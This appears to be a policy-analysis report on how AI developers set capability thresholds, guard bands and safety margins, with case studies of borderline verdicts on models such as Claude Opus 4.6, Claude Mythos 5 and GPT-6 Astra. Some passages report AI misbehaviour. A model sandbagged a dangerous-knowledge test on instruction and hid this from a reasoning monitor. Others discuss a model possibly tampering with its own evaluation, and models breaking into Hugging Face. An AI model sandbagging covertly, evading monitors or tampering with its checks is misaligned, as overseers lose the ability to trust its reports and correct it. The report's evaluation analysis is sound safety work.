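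### Turning the cut-off into a margin

The developer has to convert its cut-off into a test score so that engineers know which result should make them act. Measurement scientists solved a version of this problem for inspectors who check, for example, whether waste water contains too much mercury. Their method appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes on behalf of several measurement bodies.

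An inspector who passes every sample that measures below the legal limit will make many mistakes near it. A sample that measures just under the limit has almost a 50% chance of being over, because the error could have gone either way. The guide's remedy is a guard band, a strip below the limit in which the inspector treats samples as failures. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a measurement, and on how often the inspector is willing to be wrong. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then:

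acting point = threshold − z × standard error

Here z is 1.64 for a 5% chance of a miss and 2.33 for a 1% chance. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 2-fold uplift and its trial has a standard error of 0.2. The acting points are:

at 5%: 2 − 1.64 × 0.2 = 1.67-fold

at 1%: 2 − 2.33 × 0.2 = 1.53-fold

A model that measured 1.6-fold would need the safeguards under the 1% rule but not under the 5% rule. Each percentage is the chance that a model measuring exactly at the acting point is over the threshold. A model that measures lower has a smaller chance.

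An inspector can also put the guard band on the other side of the limit, so that nobody suffers a penalty without clear evidence. In an example from OIML, police use a radar with a standard error of 2% of the speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at about 107 km/h. An AI developer that waited until it was 95% sure its model had crossed the threshold would act only at 2.33-fold. Between 1.67-fold and 2.33-fold, the same evidence would lead a cautious developer to act and one that demands proof to wait.

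Demanding proof makes sense for speeding tickets, because a wrongful ticket punishes an innocent driver, while letting one speeder go adds only a little danger. When a model might help someone build biological weapons, missing a real crossing would do more harm than a false alarm, so the guard band belongs below the threshold.

Inspectors call the chance of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk, because those are the people each mistake usually harms. When an inspector uses no guard band, the guide describes the risk as shared because the producer and user have at least implicitly agreed to share it. The people who would die in a biological attack have not made such an agreement with an AI developer.

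Two of the guide's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that the inspector has already corrected for every known systematic error, but developers seldom know how far weak elicitation has lowered a model's score. The second, used in the worked figures, is that the measurement provides nearly all the information. A developer may already know, for instance, that a slightly weaker model measured 1.9-fold last month, and should then trust a surprisingly low result less.

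Factories also have the advantage that they can aim for the middle of the permitted range, so few of their products come near a limit. AI developers keep making their models more capable, so they are likely to have one inside the guard band eventually.

### Allowing for weak elicitation and for growth

The developer can allow for weak elicitation by adding to a model's test results the uplift it thinks its testers failed to draw out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. That is the right direction, but OpenAI does not say how much to add. A developer can estimate the amount by retesting an older model with today's tools and prompts and seeing how far its results rise.

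The developer must also allow for growth, because a model can become more useful after testing. The developer may fine-tune it or connect it to new tools, and users discover better ways of working with it. If uplift tends to grow by 0.1 every six months, a developer that tests twice a year should subtract 0.1, and one that tests annually should subtract 0.2.

The table applies both allowances to the earlier figures, using assumed values of 0.2 for uplift hidden by weak elicitation and 0.1 for growth before the next test. The last row allows for error in these guesses, with an invented standard error of 0.15. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard error becomes √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25.

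| Acting point after allowing for | 5% chance of a miss | 1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the trial | 1.67-fold | 1.53-fold |
| Weak elicitation as well | 1.47-fold | 1.33-fold |
| Growth before the next test as well | 1.37-fold | 1.23-fold |
| Error in the two allowances as well | 1.29-fold | 1.12-fold |

A model that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so in the last row the 1% rule's margin covers almost the whole distance between a useless model and the threshold. Better measurement narrows the margin. Quadrupling the number of participants would cut the trial's standard error from 0.2 to 0.1 and raise the first row's acting point at 5% from 1.67-fold to 1.84-fold. With a standard error above 0.61, a model could not pass the 5% rule even if the trial found no uplift.

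A developer that tests more often can also keep a narrower margin, because capabilities have less time to grow between tests. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 commentary, accepted a gap of up to six months between tests for the models of the time. It adds that once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, people should be uncomfortable with a developer that relies on a buffer and a test several months old. Testing the final version before each release would be safer, but it is expensive, delays the release and tempts laboratories to rush the tests.

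### What the rule makes of a real trial

In their eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not calculate the chance that the true figure exceeds 2, so the arithmetic here is again this report's.

Ratios like these usually have a lopsided distribution that becomes symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians call log-normal. On that scale, the middle of the interval is 1.39-fold and the standard error is 0.32:

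(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ 3.92 = 0.32

(ln 2 − ln 1.39) ÷ 0.32 = 1.12 standard errors

The chance that the true uplift exceeds 2-fold is about 13%, because a normal distribution has about that much of its probability more than 1.12 standard errors above its centre. Centring the distribution on the published estimate of 1.42 raises the chance to 14%. The chance that the models made novices less likely to succeed is similar, at about 15%.

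A 13% chance is well above cut-offs of 5% and 1%, so a developer with a 2-fold threshold and either cut-off should apply its safeguards, even though the trial's main result showed no benefit from the models. To justify leaving the safeguards off, the developer would have to believe that a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

With errors this large, the trial could have cleared hardly any model. The estimate would have had to be 1.18-fold or lower to meet the 5% rule, and 0.94-fold or lower to meet the 1% rule. An estimate of 0.94-fold would mean that novices did slightly worse with the models than without them. If the middle estimate had stayed at 1.39-fold, a trial with about 330 participants instead of 153 could have met the 5% rule, and one with about 660 could have met the 1% rule.

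The 13% estimate treats the interval as a probability distribution for the true uplift. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, which could make the measured uplift too low, or for later growth in uplift. If newer models or better-trained users raised the uplift by a fifth, the chance of exceeding 2-fold would rise from 13% to 29%.

It also assumes that uplift on one task equals uplift on a whole attack. An attacker has to complete several tasks in a row, and small gains could multiply. A 1.15-fold uplift on each of five tasks would double the chance of finishing all five. There is about a 72% chance that the true uplift per task is higher than 1.15-fold. The trial's main comparison showed no sign that gains multiply, but too few people finished to rule it out. The assumption about how tasks combine therefore affects the answer far more than the choice between a 5% and a 1% cut-off.

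### Margins that developers have kept

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set an exact margin. It measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic aimed for a 6-fold buffer between the level at which a model would trigger its tests and the level at which the danger began, and promised to test after every 4-fold increase. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could therefore grow 4-fold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Training could continue during the tests, and if all went well, Anthropic would pause with a model slightly below that level.

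The same policy accounted for elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing after further training and other improvements that cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

The buffer was also meant to help if a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the 2024 changes, quotes the original rule for this case. Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

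A 6-fold increase in computing power doesn't correspond to any known increase in danger. The buffer might be too small if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, or far larger than necessary if it developed slowly. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the buffer and the 1% figure. It still hoped to set a precise buffer, but said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large it should be.

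That is a good argument against trusting the number 6 but a weaker one for having no number, because an uncertain developer could have published a wider buffer and explained the guess. Anthropic instead required a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. To make that case under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model without its safety training, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing. It left a margin in case someone stole the model or modified it in the months after testing, though it admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, a named officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4-fold step.

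An early review shows how hard it is for outsiders to check this standard. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that some tests might have produced slightly better results with standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. The company concluded that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. That may well be right, but it did not state the distance, so outsiders cannot tell how large an elicitation error would have changed the conclusion.

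In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic builds some of the margin into the thresholds. It asks for a safety argument about sabotage by AI systems once it is "plausible" that the systems could carry it out, which should be well before anyone has shown that they can. For automated research, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder safeguards, may be sensible.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests to flag a model that may reach a dangerous capability before the next assessment. It may lower an alert threshold or test more often if progress is so fast that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. This buffer allows for growth and can change with the pace of progress, whereas Anthropic's 6-fold figure was fixed. Google does not publish the buffer's size.

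An alert also commits Google to less than Anthropic's original buffer did. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous capability and draws up a response plan. If the model is still quite far away, the plan may be only more testing. Anthropic's first policy required a pause at the equivalent point unless the safeguards were ready. A margin that leads only to an investigation gives the developer time, but it protects the public only if the developer finishes investigating and has safeguards in place before the model reaches the dangerous capability.

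Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI have a framework that sets two lines for each danger, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable threshold. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication.

The decision rule supports having two lines, because cheap safeguards are worth applying at a lower probability of crossing than expensive ones. In the invented example, suppose basic monitoring costs $9 million a year and prevents half of the 200 added deaths, or $1 billion of harm. Monitoring is then worth having once the chance of crossing exceeds 0.9%. The full safeguards cost $81 million more and prevent another 80 deaths, or $800 million of harm, so they are worth adding only above about 10%. A developer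 that used a single 5% trigger for both would start monitoring too late and add the full safeguards too early.

When OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it incorporates "appropriate safety margins", which the EU's Code of Practice also calls for. As an example of such a margin, OpenAI says it has taken the precaution of treating models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence.

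Such a margin sensibly widens when the evidence is poor, as a guard band does. But it covers only what the model can do now, with no allowance for growth in capability before the next test. It also has no stated width, so two teams at OpenAI could apply it to the same results and disagree. The sentence describes what OpenAI has done, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

### Objections to a wide margin

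A wide margin puts safeguards on many harmless models. If a developer acts at a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, it will be wrong 19 times out of 20 for models right at that cut-off. The rule already includes the burden on legitimate users in F, so a developer that finds F is larger than it thought should raise the cut-off. It can also reduce the burden of each false alarm, for example by filtering only the most dangerous topics or exempting vetted researchers, and the rule then justifies acting at a lower probability.

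If a company announces for ten models in a row that it cannot rule out a catastrophic ability, and nothing happens, its staff and governments may also start to ignore the warnings. That could be a mistake, because even if each model had an independent 5% chance of being over the threshold, there would be a 60% chance that none of them was. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing its probability and by keeping "possible" separate from "confirmed", as OpenAI did with Astra in August and September 2026. Observers could then check, over many models, whether about 5% of those given a 5% probability turned out to be over the threshold. This would be slow at best, since no one may ever learn whether a particular model was.

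The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows F and M well enough to compare them. In the invented example, the cut-off is 5% if there are 20 attempts a year and 0.5% if there are 200. If there are 2, the safeguards prevent only $180 million of harm and the cut-off is 50%. Including even a small chance of human extinction in M can push the cut-off so low that no model would ever pass. Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle uncertainty as a question of values, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count.

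This is a strong reason to distrust any precise cut-off, but a developer still has to weigh the costs, even if it refuses to estimate them. If it releases a model with a 13% chance of being over the threshold, it has acted as though a miss were less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, even if it never did the calculation. Often it only needs to judge whether a miss is more or less than that many times as bad, which is much easier than estimating F and M. When the answer could go either way, it can show how the decision changes across the plausible range.

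The developer's interests can distort the ratio more than ignorance does, because the developer pays most of the cost of a false alarm while strangers suffer most of the harm from a miss. In the invented example, a company that expected to bear only 1% of the harm would value the safeguards' benefit at $18 million a year. Since the safeguards cost $90 million, the company would leave them off even if it were certain that its model had crossed the threshold.

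## What developers did in borderline cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times applied stronger safeguards to a model that they had not shown to be over a threshold. They did so despite a possible incentive to leave safeguards off, since a company bears the burden of every false alarm but little of the harm from a miss. In other cases they decided that a model fell short of the threshold but conceded that they were unsure.

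### Biological weapons in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons. The evidence was borderline. The model gave a 2.53-fold uplift in the planning trial, where the limit was 2.8-fold, and had mixed results on two long virology tasks. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not claim that it had. It therefore released Opus 4 with its "level 3" protections, which it had never used before.

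Anthropic had been working on these protections for months and had published its plans for them in October 2024. The plans included classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also made the security half of the standard slightly easier to meet by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

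Later evidence is mixed. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models of Opus 4's generation, found no clear benefit to novices, though it could not rule out a doubling of their chances. But later models did better on the virology tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% and 88%, above the 80% that suggested a model had crossed the threshold. If those tasks are a fair guide, Anthropic would soon have needed the protections anyway, and because it acted early, they were already in place.

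OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry without having shown that the agent could give novices meaningful help. In June, OpenAI had seen its models approaching the threshold and set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

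More than a year later, OpenAI still relied on precaution in biology. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set a cut-off for each based on human experts' scores. Because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, it also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
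|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the upper-bound figures, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because of its refusals, and OpenAI suspects that this test and the one with unpublished protocols are saturated. On the other two tests, Astra scored above one cut-off and below the other. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still lacked conclusive evidence, and it said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

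### GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in that field, as a precaution and without proof that it had crossed the threshold.

The precaution covered misuse by customers better than misbehaviour by the model. Despite critics' objections, OpenAI left out the safeguards against misalignment, on the grounds that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution, but it did not treat uncertainty about its autonomy the same way.

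Later events made the caution about hacking look sensible. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. By September, OpenAI had retired two sets of hacking exercises that it had used to assess the High level, because its models had saturated them. The models involved were later and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, so these events don't show what it could do. But they suggest that waiting for proof would have left OpenAI only a few months to build its defences.

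### Twenty-five days with Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day. It cited internal tests from the preceding days and the views of experts, but gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* emphasised that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Even so, OpenAI restricted work on Astra immediately. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

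On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. By then, it had gathered several kinds of evidence, some much more informative than others.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it can get in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This was the most striking score but one of the least useful, because the flaws were old enough that Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in.

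OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that became known only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days itself and used them in its attacks. This was better evidence, but most of the exercise still involved exploiting flaws that people had already found, and OpenAI's threshold requires a model to find its own.

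The tests closest to the threshold's wording used real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents at once. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra first targeted a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws and could give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

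OpenAI attributed its verdict to the investigation as a whole. The work on real targets probably mattered most, because it was the only part in which Astra found unknown flaws in well-defended products and exploited them with almost no help. A model can score high on known flaws without being able to find new ones. After the browser and operating system attacks, it was hard to argue that Astra lacked the ability, and the remaining doubt was mostly about how many such systems it could defeat.

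Results from Irregular, an outside security company, could have supported a milder verdict. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the flaws Astra found were serious, including one that would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

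The two sets of results may differ because the testers elicited the model's capabilities differently. OpenAI gave Astra days of work on a single target and dozens of subsidiary agents, while Irregular ran a large number of challenges without access to the public internet. The testers may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI described its tests as a lower bound on what Astra could do and decided that the model had crossed the threshold. It could have argued instead that its two successes were not "many" systems, or that asking Astra to adapt its browser attack was human intervention.

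By then, the stricter verdict placed little burden on OpenAI. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", but OpenAI had applied the Critical rating to the model's capability and found that safeguards reduced the risk enough. The August decision was a greater burden, and OpenAI made it when it knew less and had less protection in place.

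### The staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. At the time, a model crossed that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Doing most of the researcher's short tasks was not enough, because the job also requires working with colleagues and sustaining long projects.

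Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that a model was below the dangerous-capability threshold, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. One test required the model to make a program run faster. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its usual performance on this test when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the program ran 427 times as fast, above the test's cut-off of 100 times.

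Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with the scaffolding (the software around the model) available then or soon afterwards, but that some thought it could already do so with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Which answer applies depends on how much the scaffolding could improve within a few months, and the employees had to guess that.

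It was reasonable for Anthropic to survey its staff, who use the models every day and know what a junior researcher does. Anthropic also asked them to look three months ahead, which allowed for some growth. But there were problems with how it asked. METR, which had access to the questions, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

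The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Under the decision rule, a 50% cut-off makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. A developer with a cut-off of 5% or 10% would learn almost nothing from sixteen people who all ticked that box.

Five of the sixteen employees did not tick it at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure in a conversation that they don't feel in a survey, and that Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more danger. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the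 conversations.

One of the five participants had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore objected to Anthropic's claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

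The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out. It put the crucial question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for a chance below 1%. METR has also run trials with software developers on how much AI changes their work, and it doubts that people can judge this for themselves.

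METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger the threshold stands for, a problem no survey could fix. A model might carry out all the experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction of research. That model would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion, but some of the best support for it came only after the release.

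In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi judged the model fit for release at level 3 but wrote that the system for deciding so "has broken down" and that other developers' systems are worse. In the second part of the review, thezvi doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects to Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, since a model with bad intentions could have tampered with its own results. Anthropic had raised this danger itself and answered that it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals in the model, which the critique calls circular reasoning.

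Anthropic did make a wrong verdict less serious by treating Opus 4.6 roughly as it would have treated a model over the threshold. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write reports to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on subjective judgements about capability. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, within days of the release.

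### Novel weapons and state programmes

Anthropic also judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. The automated tests no longer gave reassurance here either, because the model scored above the rule-out line on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Claude model had done.

The reassuring evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who had Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who had used Opus 4.5. An average below 1.8 would have concerned Anthropic. It had lowered this threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, which meant future models could give more help before raising concern. The change did not affect the conclusion, since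 6.6 is well above both figures.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 is less reliable because its users had four days for the task, while Opus 4.6's had three. In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists wrote plans for novel biological work. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but the judges did not broadly rate any plan as both creative and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold but acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty", partly because the company has little access to information about who might attempt such an attack.

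The next model to come close was Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic treated it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These statements are compatible because two weeks earlier, on 26 May, Anthropic had replaced "significantly" in this threshold with its test of whether a model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model can be very useful to a team without replacing its best scientist. Under the older wording, Anthropic's admission would have come close to conceding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, though that version also required greater harm. Anthropic said the revision better matched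 the danger it had in mind, but changing the threshold shortly before a close verdict invites the suspicion that it did so with its next model in mind.

jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a weak source because it is a personal wiki, describes a planning exercise in which teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If the account is accurate, the model made up for at least some of the general biologists' missing specialist expertise. But the specialists in the exercise may not have been among the few hundred whom the threshold refers to, and turning a good plan into a working weapon would take much more work.

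Anthropic acted more cautiously than its verdict required. According to the cybersecurity company SOCRadar, Anthropic broadened the biology filters on Fable 5, the version of the model with extra safeguards, beyond a narrow set of questions about weapons. It did this partly because it was worried about well-resourced attackers, the group it thought Mythos 5 could help.

In September 2026, Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the corresponding version of Fable. An outside review of that decision also found that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised parts of the testing. Nobody has since shown that either verdict on novel weapons was wrong, but this is only weak evidence that they were right, because such a mistake could stay hidden for years.

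OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra that month. Its Critical threshold in biology covers models that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or create one entirely without human help. OpenAI tested Astra on four prediction tasks based on harmless or low-risk laboratory data, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra missed the cut-off on all four. It came closest on a task about viral shells used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that task was nearly identical. Astra was much further from the cut-off on the other three tasks.

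OpenAI called these cut-offs preliminary and said that three were difficult to set. For those three, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the cut-offs are in the wrong place, Astra's falling short of all four is less reassuring than it appears. But its lack of progress on the closest task is somewhat reassuring wherever the cut-off belongs.

Another result in the Astra evaluation weakens every verdict of "not crossed". When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Astra did this on instruction, and there is no sign that it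 held back in the biology tests, but a low score is weaker evidence when the model can hide its ability.

### Did developers take precautions mainly when they were cheap?

A sceptic could explain these decisions without referring to danger, by supposing that developers say "we cannot rule it out" when the safeguards are ready and "not crossed" when the safeguards would be expensive. The table lists each verdict beside the state of the safeguards that the threshold required.

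| Model and date | Threshold | Verdict | Main evidence | Safeguards for that threshold | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Known biological and chemical weapons | Not ruled out | 2.53-fold uplift against a limit of 2.8 | In preparation since 2024 | Applied them |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as crossed | No proof of help to novices | Planned publicly a month earlier | Applied them |
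| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | Treated as crossed | No proof of crossing | Partly in dispute | Applied those against misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated research | Not crossed | Saturated tests, survey of 16 staff | Security in place, report promised | Published the report anyway |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | State weapons programmes | Not crossed | 6.6 critical errors against a limit of 1.8 | Beyond those in use | Kept level 3 |
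| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel weapons | Not crossed, "much less clear" | Significant uplift for well-resourced actors | Existing filters could be extended | Broadened its filters |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cyber | Not ruled out | Early tests and expert opinion | Unfinished | Tightened controls, paused some work |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical, cyber | Crossed | Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Sufficient, according to OpenAI | Released it two days later |
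| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Novel weapons | Not crossed, some uncertainty | Expert judgement and tests | Same filters as before | Kept them |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, biology | Not crossed | Missed all four cut-offs | Preparation only beginning | Kept the High safeguards |

The 2025 decisions about biological risk fit the sceptic's account well, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent months preparing before they invoked precaution. The GPT-5.3-Codex decision fits too, since OpenAI was cautious about whether the model had crossed the threshold but interpreted its own policy narrowly when deciding which safeguards that required.

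The two biology verdicts on Astra can be compared more closely, because the company, the model and the month are the same. OpenAI had run High safeguards for over a year, and it kept them based on three test results, two of which it thought might be worthless. It was only beginning to prepare Critical safeguards, and it judged that Astra fell short of that level, using cut-offs it called preliminary. But the evidence also differed. Astra was over most of the High cut-offs and under all the Critical ones, so an honest assessor with no stake in the cost of safeguards could have given the same two verdicts.

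Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 raise the same difficulty. It made both under the same version of its policy, which required it to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. It applied this standard strictly to Opus 4, when the protections were nearly ready. For Opus 4.6, it admitted substantial uncertainty about the threshold for state weapons programmes, which required stronger protections than it had in use, but concluded that the model fell short. Again, the evidence can explain the difference, since Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was close to 2.8, while the 6.6 errors for Opus 4.6 were far above 1.8.

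Two cases are evidence against the sceptic's view. In one, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold, even though crossing it would have required little more of the company, because the security was in place and it had already promised the report. Anthropic may have had other reasons to avoid saying the model had crossed the threshold, such as the attention this would attract, but the burden of the safeguards wasn't one of them.

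The August decision on Astra is the stronger counterexample. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached its highest cyber threshold while the safeguards were unfinished, which delayed an important product. OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because it was already tightening its security after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a conference that same week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The break-in had also made the danger unusually hard to dismiss, and it is difficult to know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without it.

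Much of the pattern could also arise because developers build safeguards for the thresholds they expect to reach next. OpenAI prepared its biology safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the High level, so the safeguards were ready when a model reached it. Precautionary verdicts would then coincide with ready safeguards even if cost had no influence on anyone's judgement.

Ten verdicts from two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the companies chose which evidence to publish. The cases do show that the burden of building safeguards doesn't fully explain the verdicts, but they give no reason to think it has no effect. If it does affect them, a verdict of "not crossed" deserves the least trust when the developer has not yet built the safeguards that crossing would require. Developers most often lack those safeguards for the highest thresholds,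 where failing to recognize a crossing would do the most harm.

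## What risk remains after safeguards

Once a developer treats a model as over a capability threshold, whether because it has proof or as a precaution, its decision depends on how much danger would get past the safeguards. For misuse, this residual risk depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often every safeguard in their way fails, and how much the model then improves their chances:

added deaths = attempts × share of attempts that get past safeguards × rise in chance of success × deaths per success

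A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, for instance by breaking into a system to finish a task. The model itself then makes the attempts, and their number depends on how well the developer has trained it and how much work people give it. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to cover both harm from malicious users and harm the model causes on its own.

### When two layers share a weakness

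In the invented example with 20 attempts a year, a model at the 2-fold threshold adds 200 expected deaths if it has no safeguards. Suppose that training the model to refuse dangerous requests stops 90% of attempts to get its help. That leaves 20 deaths, the most the developer will accept. The developer then adds a classifier that would also stop 90% by itself. If the two layers fail independently, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and 2 deaths remain.

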